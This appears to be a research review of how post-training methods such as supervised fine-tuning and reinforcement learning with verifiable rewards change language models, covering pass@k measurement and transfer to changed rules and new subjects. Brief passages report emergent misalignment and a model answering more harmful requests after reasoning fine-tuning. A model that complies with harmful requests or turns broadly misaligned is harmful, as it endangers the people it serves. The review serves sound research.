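# How post-training shapes language models, and whether it extends what they can extrapolate to

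## What post-training does and what would count as extrapolation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train a base model to predict an enormous amount of existing text. They then post-train it by training it on example answers and rewarding good answers that it generates, until it follows instructions, reasons at length before answering and answers in a particular style.

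Researchers disagree about what post-training adds. A post-trained model solves many problems on which its base model usually fails. Post-training may have given it a new ability, or may only have made it succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. In the second case, pretraining roughly sets the range of problems a model can solve, however much reinforcement learning follows. New abilities, by contrast, might carry over to harder problems, changed rules or subjects that the training never covered. The same question applies to conduct, since a model trained to be honest in one kind of task may or may not be honest in another.

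### The training stages and their signals

In pretraining, the training signal is the actual next token in the text, and nobody grades the model's output. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical mix of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, cut into sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

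Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective and changes the data. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion more carefully curated tokens and extended the model's context, the text it can handle at once, from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places mid-training between pretraining and post-training in the amount of computation used, and says it usually serves to add domains and lengthen context. Mid-training complicates many post-training experiments because curated data can contain a great deal of worked reasoning. Much of the skill of a "base model" that has been through mid-training may come from examples it was trained on just before the experiment began.

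Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining but applies it to answers that developers have chosen. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common on the web. After SFT, it answers "Paris". The amount of data varies enormously. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, while the flagship K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens. SFT trains the model only to copy the answers it is given, so the model gets no direct feedback on its own mistakes.

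Who wrote the answers makes a large difference. In distillation, a stronger model writes them, so the student may train on solutions it would almost never have produced. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes its own answers, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. RFT can make a rare success common, but every training example is an answer the model had already written.

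Many developers also train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes the effect as mostly a change in style, with a smaller gain in capability.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and returns 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, it runs unit tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and the training step makes the successful ones more probable. This cycle repeats, sometimes with hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. The reasoning before the answer is not graded separately, so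 one bit of feedback may apply to several thousand tokens. But the model trains on its own current output and learns from its failures as well as its successes.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models. In practice, pipelines are more complicated. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in January 2025, went through a short SFT stage, a long reinforcement-learning run, a second SFT stage on about 800,000 examples (many filtered from the model's own output) and a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining, and reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since. Several laboratories now train separate specialist models,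 each with its own SFT and RLVR, and then distil them into a single student model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

Researchers therefore can't learn much about any one stage from the finished product alone. They have to compare checkpoints, the saved copies of a model before and after a stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies an open model whose developers released the weights from every major stage, which is still unusual. Without such a release, researchers must run the stage themselves or use whatever pairs of checkpoints the laboratories have published.

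### How a group of answers becomes an update

The commonest algorithm for RLVR in the research literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and answer i, with reward r_i, receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. The full method also limits the size of each step and can penalise drift from a reference model, but correctness affects the update only through the advantage.

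Take eight answers of which one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. Other mixtures give other weights:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
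| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

So GRPO gives a lot of weight to a rare success, largely because it divides by the standard deviation. Some researchers regard this division as a bias, and Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. A lone success among eight attempts counts 2.65 times as much as a success in an evenly split group under ordinary GRPO, but only 1.75 times as much under Dr. GRPO. The variant therefore puts less weight on problems that the model can barely solve.

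The first row of the table matters most for the dispute about new abilities. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains, if every answer fails, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the result is 0 instead of an undefined 0/0.) The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, and this is most likely to happen with the hardest problems in the training set.

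If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, about 19% of groups of 16 contain no success. For one that it solves one time in 1,000, about 98% contain none, and the model would need an average of about 63 groups, or about a thousand answers, to get one with any training signal. Some training systems drop the groups with no success and use the computation elsewhere.

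This arithmetic gives a mechanical reason to expect that RLVR works mostly on what a model can already do, but it does not prove it. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on problems it solves one time in ten can change its success rate on a problem it has never solved. Only experiments can show how far this effect extends.

### Counting what a model can do at all

Average accuracy on one attempt, called pass@1, depends on both how many problems a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. To separate the two, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that Codex, OpenAI's early code model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

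Taking exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the correct ones, c, and computed for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 answers and 2 are correct, and the quantity wanted is pass@3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers out of ten, and 56 ways to pick three out of the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49. That shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average, because the chance of k failures is a convex function of the success rate, and errors in a measured rate therefore inflate it.

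When the true probability p of solving a problem in one try is known, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives two examples. A problem with a 1% chance of success per try has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 tries. If the chance per try is one in 10,000, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is only 2.5%.

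A model with a higher pass@1 can have a lower pass@k when k is large. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any try. Its pass@1 is 20%, and within 32 tries it solves nearly all of them. A second model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 60%. The first model overtakes it at five tries. The second model is the better choice for anyone who wants a right answer on the first try, though the first can solve more of the problems with repeated tries.

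Measured performance also depends on the sampling temperature and the limit on answer length. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps only when there are many tries. Yang found that, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a model ran out of room in 30.6% of its answers before the RLVR under study and 12.2% after it. With 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so when the limit is tight, part of an apparent gain in ability can come from giving shorter answers.

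A correct answer by luck also becomes more likely as k grows. Many of these experiments use the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 blind guesses, the chance of getting a problem right at least once is about 64%. So at large k, somebody has to read the reasoning, or the test has to be one that guessing cannot pass, such as a good set of unit tests.

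### New relative to a budget

A language model gives every finite answer some probability unless the sampling rules forbid it, so it isn't useful to define a new ability as an answer that the base model could never give. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax function, the last step of the network, turns any finite scores into probabilities above zero, so every token has some chance at every position. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that even random tokens would spell out a correct solution if k, the number of sampled answers, were astronomically large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniformly random sampling would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in 10^500 draws.

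"New" can therefore only mean new relative to a number of tries. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's chance of solving it is above a set threshold. In practice, they draw n answers to each question and record which questions have at least one success. A question with success probability s is recorded with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so questions with s far below 1/n rarely appear. Here, a model's *effective support* is the set of answers it produces often enough to appear in a feasible number of samples. Its *reasoning boundary* is the set of problems it solves at least once within a large, stated sampling budget. Training expands the boundary if problems enter that set, and it can also shrink the boundary if others drop out.

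A model that fails a question in a small number of attempts may still be able to solve it. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained by reinforcement learning from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Among the questions that took the longest searches, the starting model failed some in all sixteen attempts, and the trained agent solved more than 20% of these in at least some attempts. The paper takes this as evidence of ability beyond the starting model's. But a model with a 5% success rate on a question has a 0.44 probability of failing sixteen times in a row, and a 0.56 probability of succeeding at least once in sixteen more attempts without training. Some of the apparent gain would therefore have appeared anyway. Even 256 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 1.2%.

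Individual steps of an answer can also be checked for novelty. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a model from scratch on an artificial grammar, where a program can label each step of a solution as a known rule, a valid shortcut that was not among the rules in pretraining, or an error. The shortcuts are new relative to a known training set, and nobody can establish that for a model trained on much of the web.

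### Distance from the training data

Extrapolation, as the word is used here, is success (or the trained behaviour) on inputs that differ from the training data in some stated way. The experiments on post-training use five kinds of difference:

- a changed rule, as when a model trains on a card game in which jack, queen and king all count as 10 and then plays one in which they count as 11, 12 and 13;
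- a harder or longer problem, such as adding ten-digit numbers after practice on five-digit ones;
- a new combination of known skills, such as reversing a word and then dropping its vowels, when training covered each operation only by itself;
- a new subject, such as chemistry questions after training on mathematics alone;
- a new situation for a trained disposition, such as whether a model that gets rewards for admitting errors in its code also admits errors in medical advice.

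Distance from the training data is separate from effective support. A model trained on one version of the card game may win at the other version, which is extrapolation. If the base model would also have won at that other version once in fifty tries, training has made an existing ability reliable on a task the model never practised, without expanding its effective support. Training can also expand support without extrapolation, by raising success on a whole family of problems from practically zero to near certainty while leaving the model unable to solve problems just outside that family.

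The question of support matters less for dispositions, because almost any model can produce a lie or a confession if sampled enough times. The relevant measure is how often it does so in the new situation. Dispositions may also carry over in unwanted ways. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces harmful behaviour on unrelated questions.

### Two positions and what they predict

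Yue and colleagues gave the main statement of the view that RLVR only sharpens. On this view, the model learns from its own samples, so training can make correct answers it already sometimes writes more likely, but has nothing to reinforce where it never writes one. The view predicts that pass@1 rises, that the trained model's advantage over the base model shrinks as k grows, and that the base model matches or overtakes it at large k, because concentrating on favoured solutions reduces variety. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling repeatedly from models before and after training. They exempt distillation, which can bring in solutions from a teacher. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, makes the related point that gaps between base and trained models often narrow once both get the same number of tries.

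*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reviews some of the evidence for sharpening that does not rely on pass@k. Karan and Du matched RLVR's performance without any training by resampling a base model's answers, guided by the model's own probabilities. Venhoff and colleagues found directions of activity inside the networks that correspond to reasoning moves already present in base models, and concluded that post-training teaches a model when to use them. Neither result rules out new solutions built from old moves, because a base model may have the moves but never have used them in the right sequence.

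The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can build abilities, as it did in Go, where programs found strategies through self-play. If so, pass@1 and pass@k should both rise, and the trained model should keep its lead even at the largest practical k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) calls the result sharpening when pass@1 improves but pass@k at larger k stays flat or falls, and expansion when both improve. It reports both patterns, depending on whether SFT came before the reinforcement learning. Its largest k was 32, though, so a base model might still catch up at higher k.

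A simple calculation suggests why the two camps can disagree about the same process. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 tries, too rarely to show up in an ordinary number of samples. Now suppose that training on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9. The model will then complete the solution about one time in three. Training only sharpened steps the base model could already do, but pass@k would record a new ability because complete solutions went from practically nonexistent to common. Hu and colleagues propose a similar reconciliation in their survey, in which reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only when earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

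Lambert long argued that post-training draws out potential already in the base model, a view he calls the elicitation theory. He now expects it to hold mainly for light post-training and less for the compute-heavy runs at the frontier. Most published comparisons use small models and modest runs, so a finding of pure sharpening in them may not carry over to the largest ones. The choice of test can also bias the result. If the base model already solves nearly every problem in 256 tries, it has little room to improve, and pass@k at that budget would stay flat under either position.

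## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tested on changed rules and new subjects

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on changed rules. The researchers trained copies of one model on a task, some with SFT and some with RL, then changed a rule of the task and tested them again. RL had raised the model's score under the new rule, while SFT had lowered it. Other groups have since got much better results from SFT by changing the training data or training for longer, so the title's claim is too strong.

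### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. During training, jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt stated the rule in both cases. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king worth 10, one answer is 3 × 10 − 4 − 2. If the king is worth 13, that formula gives 33, and the model needs another, such as 13 + 3 + 4 × 2.

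In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real streets and chooses an action at each point. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and "southeast", and was tested with relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a picture version, in which the model had to read the cards or recognise landmarks. The picture versions also tested the model on images that looked different while the rules stayed the same. A model trained on black suits played with red ones, and a model trained on New York routes navigated 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

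Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that takes text and images. For each task, they first trained it with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL. For RL they used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is. A program checked each answer, and after a failure the model could try again, up to five times in the card game. The SFT copies trained on one correct answer per prompt.

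To compare the methods at equal compute, Chu and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each run needed. For a model with N parameters, training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations and generating D tokens takes about 2ND. RL also has to generate the answers it learns from. In the card game, they estimated that RL generated about six tokens for each token it trained on, so training on D tokens took about 6ND + 2N(6D), or 18ND, operations. With the same compute, SFT therefore trained on about three times as many tokens as RL.

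| Test | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as pictures, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with pictures, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

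The paper shows scores under the trained rules only as curves. Under those rules, SFT did about as well as RL except on the picture version of the card game, where ten further SFT runs with other settings never exceeded 30%. So SFT taught the model most of the tasks, but what the model learned did not transfer when the rules changed.

Some of these numbers are less dramatic than they look. RL gained only 3.5 points on the card game with new values. The scores for new direction words count single steps, and neither method got above 1% for whole routes in the picture version. An episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the example routes open with a turn. A model that kept writing "east" for "left" would therefore fail at the first step and never reach the steps where its old vocabulary still worked, which may explain a score as low as 1.3%. In the test on other cities, the percentages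 correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes out of 18, so RL's gain is large but SFT's loss is a single route.

RL also helped more when the model could retry. With compute held fixed, RL with one attempt per problem raised the score on new card values by 0.48 points, and RL with ten attempts raised it by 5.99. RL may therefore have partly taught the model to recover from error messages. To test whether SFT could teach this too, Chu and colleagues used training examples that included errors and the program's messages, but the score under the new rule still fell.

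### Why RL needed some fine-tuning first

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a formula, so the rewards gave it nothing useful to learn. The initial SFT taught it the answer format. They note that whether a model needs SFT first depends on the model, since DeepSeek had trained a different base model by RL without any SFT.

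Too much SFT was also harmful. RL could not restore the lost performance when it started from a checkpoint so overfitted that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. The later survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the benefit of SFT before RL as conditional, and cites evidence that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points than late ones. It also reports that some methods seemed to beat plain SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software.

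### Fine-tuning on better data

The SFT examples in the original experiment all used the same statement of the rules and gave answers without reasoning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) changed both in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

They first reproduced the failure and looked for its cause with a deceptive test, in which the prompt gave a new rule but the program scored answers by the old one. After ordinary SFT, Llama solved 68% of card hands in this test, close to the 71% it solved under the trained rule. When the prompt stated a new rule, such as counting every face card as 5, and the program scored answers by that rule, Llama solved none. It could still do the arithmetic, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

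Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying that part. In some training examples all face cards counted as 8, in others they all counted as 9, and in others they counted as 7, 8 and 9. They also trained on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives success rates for Qwen and then Llama.

| Training | Trained rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
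|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61% / 71% | 23% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78% / 82% | 71% / 64% | 7% / 6% | 1% / 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 95% / 96% | 90% / 91% | 86% / 86% | 26% / 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 96% / 97% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% | 29% / 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 93% / 92% | 80% / 87% | 80% / 76% | 22% / 37% |

Training on varied rules nearly solved the problem when face cards counted as 5, but hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test. That test changes both the rule and the numbers, because 11, 12 and 13 never came up in the training arithmetic. Varied prompts taught the models to read the rule, but only training on reasoning taught them to calculate with unfamiliar numbers, and it put them ahead of RL on this test. With five cards, Llama still did better after RL than after either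 kind of training on reasoning. In Sokoban, where the rule change only renamed the moves, varied prompts alone raised success from zero to between 84% and 92%.

However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same task, keeping only its correct answers, so their best SFT models were trained on the output of RL. Their results show that the SFT loss can pass on a solution that generalises, but not that SFT could have found the solution without RL. They also picked the best checkpoint for each method by its average score on the tests, including those with changed rules, which favours any method whose score rises briefly and then collapses. RL was also a weak baseline in Sokoban, where Llama trained with RL reached only 43% even under the rule used in training.

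### Training length and the size of the model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether fine-tuning carries over to new subjects rather than to changed rules. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, paired with long worked reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B, and evaluated them on code, science and instruction following. They varied the length of training, the data and the model.

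How SFT on mathematics affected performance in other subjects depended heavily on the length of training. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 37.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 27.3% after one pass through the data but reached 48.5% after eight. Stopping after one pass would have suggested that SFT on mathematics damages scientific reasoning. Over the full run, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on the same test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With the number of training steps and the batch size held fixed, repeating examples helped more than using a wider variety. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

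The kind of data mattered as much. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems cut the 14B model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised the programming score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. The game involves no science or programming, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and backtracking after a mistake. The weaker 1.7B model gained much less. It copied the length of the reasoning but did not get the same results, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%, although it improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

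Training on long reasoning about mathematics also made the 14B model answer more harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the share it answered in full rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When the training used the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, the share rose only to 23.3%.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on every reasoning test, scoring 66.0% to GRPO's 19.7% on the 2024 AIME and 63.3% to 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. But the two runs used different amounts of compute, and the SFT model learned from a stronger model's solutions while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of distillation against self-improvement than of one loss function against another.

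A newer reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns the amount of data. An RL run samples many answers to each problem, while SFT usually gets far fewer. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as RL, and it matched RL when the total number of sampled answers was equal. A careful mixture of sources also worked better than data from a larger model alone, and SFT overtook RL when it had both the additional data and the mixture.

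So the original result holds for SFT on bare answers under a frozen prompt, and probably for many short SFT runs on narrow data, but not for SFT in general. RL still has a practical advantage because it needs only a program that can check answers, while SFT needs someone or something to produce the demonstrations that make it generalise.

### Staying close to the starting model

One explanation for RL's robustness is that it changes the model less. RL trains on the model's own answers, so a small adjustment is enough to favour the good ones, whereas SFT on answers from another source may require a large one. Lin and colleagues cite studies by Huan and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that RL left a model's output probabilities closer to the starting model's than SFT did, and that SFT caused more forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty that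 kept SFT close to the starting model. This improved on plain SFT when the instructions changed, but by less than varied prompts did, and it could reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to help, but not to be the main factor in that experiment.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Both methods improved performance in mathematics, but their effects on other tasks differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 7B model scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after GRPO and 30.1% after SFT.

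To compare the models, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder. This is a small extra network that describes the activity in the middle layer of two models as a combination of shared features, only a few of which are active at any moment. For each feature it learns how strongly that feature contributes to each model's activity. They then computed

score = strength in the trained model / (strength in the base model + strength in the trained model)

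A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features scored about 0.5 under both methods. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, while RL produced very few, and the same pattern appeared in a Llama model. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times that of the RL runs, and a higher rate alone tends to produce larger changes. The SFT runs also made only one pass through the data, which Ren and colleagues found can make SFT look worse than it is.

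Shi and colleagues then looked for features that might cause the transfer. On five question-answering tests outside mathematics, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were clearly more active in the RL model on all five tests. This left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. When they switched these features off, the RL models got 14% to 46% of those questions wrong. When they forced the features to a high value in the base models, those models got 12.5% to 56% of the questions right.

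Shi and colleagues repeated this on two tests they had not used to choose the features, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics). With the features switched off, the RL models could no longer solve about 24% of the selected LogiQA questions, and 18% and 12% of the PIQA ones. Amplifying the features let the base models solve 23% and 24% on LogiQA, and 28% and 33% on PIQA. They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge, and that RL strengthened the features that bring it into use.

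The gains on the unseen tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The base model had failed every selected question, so its score could only rise. LogiQA offers four options and PIQA two, so random guessing would get 25% and 50% right, and the reported gains are no higher than that. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features the paper amplified, but the paper reports no such control. It also doesn't report how amplification affected questions the base model had already answered correctly.

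### From mathematics and code to law, medicine and finance

A new subject is a larger change than a new value for the king. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models trained with RL to the models they started from. They used 16 tests covering mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

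Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 18 models even in their own area. Two coding models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 30 and 25 points in theirs, and without those two the average gain within a model's own area disappears. Part of their improvement probably came from answer format, since the starting model for one of them scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, and the RL version scored 76.8%. In other pairs, RL may not be the only difference between the starting model and the trained one. Hu, Zhu and colleagues list Nemotron-Nano-8B as a model trained to follow instructions, yet it scores 56.2% on AIME against 2.9% for its starting model, which is hard to explain without a lot of mathematics training in between.

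Training transferred well between mathematics and code. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code, and models trained only on code gained 9.49 on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Across all models trained on either or both, accuracy on knowledge-intensive tests fell by 0.27 points.

Because released models differ in many ways, Hu, Zhu and colleagues also trained their own. They used GRPO with identical settings to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason through distillation. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from a single area.

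| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
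| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Overall, training on mathematics raised accuracy on mathematics by 3.13 points and lowered it elsewhere by 1.81. None of the three runs produced a statistically significant gain outside its own area. In a longer mathematics run, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.74 points after 100 steps to 4.72 after 1,200, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.31 to 1.47. A different algorithm gave similar results. However, a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere, so training on mathematics does not always lower accuracy in other subjects.

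Hu, Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the reasoning is in different areas. They had a strong model solve 1,470 test questions and a second model label every step as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps between areas using the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over the types of step, where p and q are the shares of a type in the two areas. It is zero when the mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive questions. They argue that RL on mathematics strengthens planning and step-by-step calculation, which programming also needs, and that legal and medical questions depend more on establishing the context and recalling background, which the training did not cover.

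This fits the transfer between mathematics and code, but it can't explain all the results. The divergence is the same in both directions, whereas the transfer was not, since training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics. That run also didn't improve performance in its own area, although its training reward rose by 71%, and all three runs lost accuracy on FinBench and MedQA. Missing knowledge may be a simpler explanation in some cases. The small model scored 26.1% on MedQA before training, which is close to chance, and practising algebra doesn't teach medical facts.

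Missing knowledge may also help explain why these results differ from those of Shi and colleagues, whose models did improve on science and everyday knowledge after RL on mathematics. Their largest gain on CommonsenseQA, from 20.1% to 50.5%, came from a base model that started at chance on its five-option questions. The 7B model started at 77.6% and gained nothing. RL on mathematics may have taught the first model to answer questions using knowledge it already had. The model that Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained had already been through distillation and had less to gain in this way.

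### Transfer without a test of new ability

In these experiments, training under one rule or in one subject can change performance under another, and the outcome depends on the training data, the length of training and the starting model as well as the method. The experiments measure how often a model succeeds, usually in one attempt, rather than which problems it could ever solve. In the text card game, the starting checkpoint of Chu and colleagues already solved 11.5% of hands under the new rule, and RL raised that to 15.0%. In text navigation, the starting checkpoint already chose the right action 80.8% of the time with the new direction words. Gains of this size could come entirely from hands and streets that the starting checkpoints would have got right on another try. Hu, Zhu and colleagues ran each AIME problem 16 times but averaged the results instead of counting the problems solved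 at least once.

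## Repeated sampling from models before and after reinforcement learning

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues released the first large comparison of pass@k in models before and after reinforcement learning, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the base models solved more with hundreds of tries. Other groups have since found the same pattern in many more models, including models that work as agents. They disagree about its cause, and some have found real gains from reinforcement learning despite the pattern.

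### The first large comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues took models that other groups had trained with RLVR from base models, without SFT first, and compared each with its base. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the AIME. For programming and for mathematics with pictures, the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, because RLVR on raw base models is unstable for these tasks. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6, usually with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

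The pass@k curves crossed on all the mathematics tests, typically after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME scores, began as much as 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind with more tries. The programming and picture tests gave similar results.

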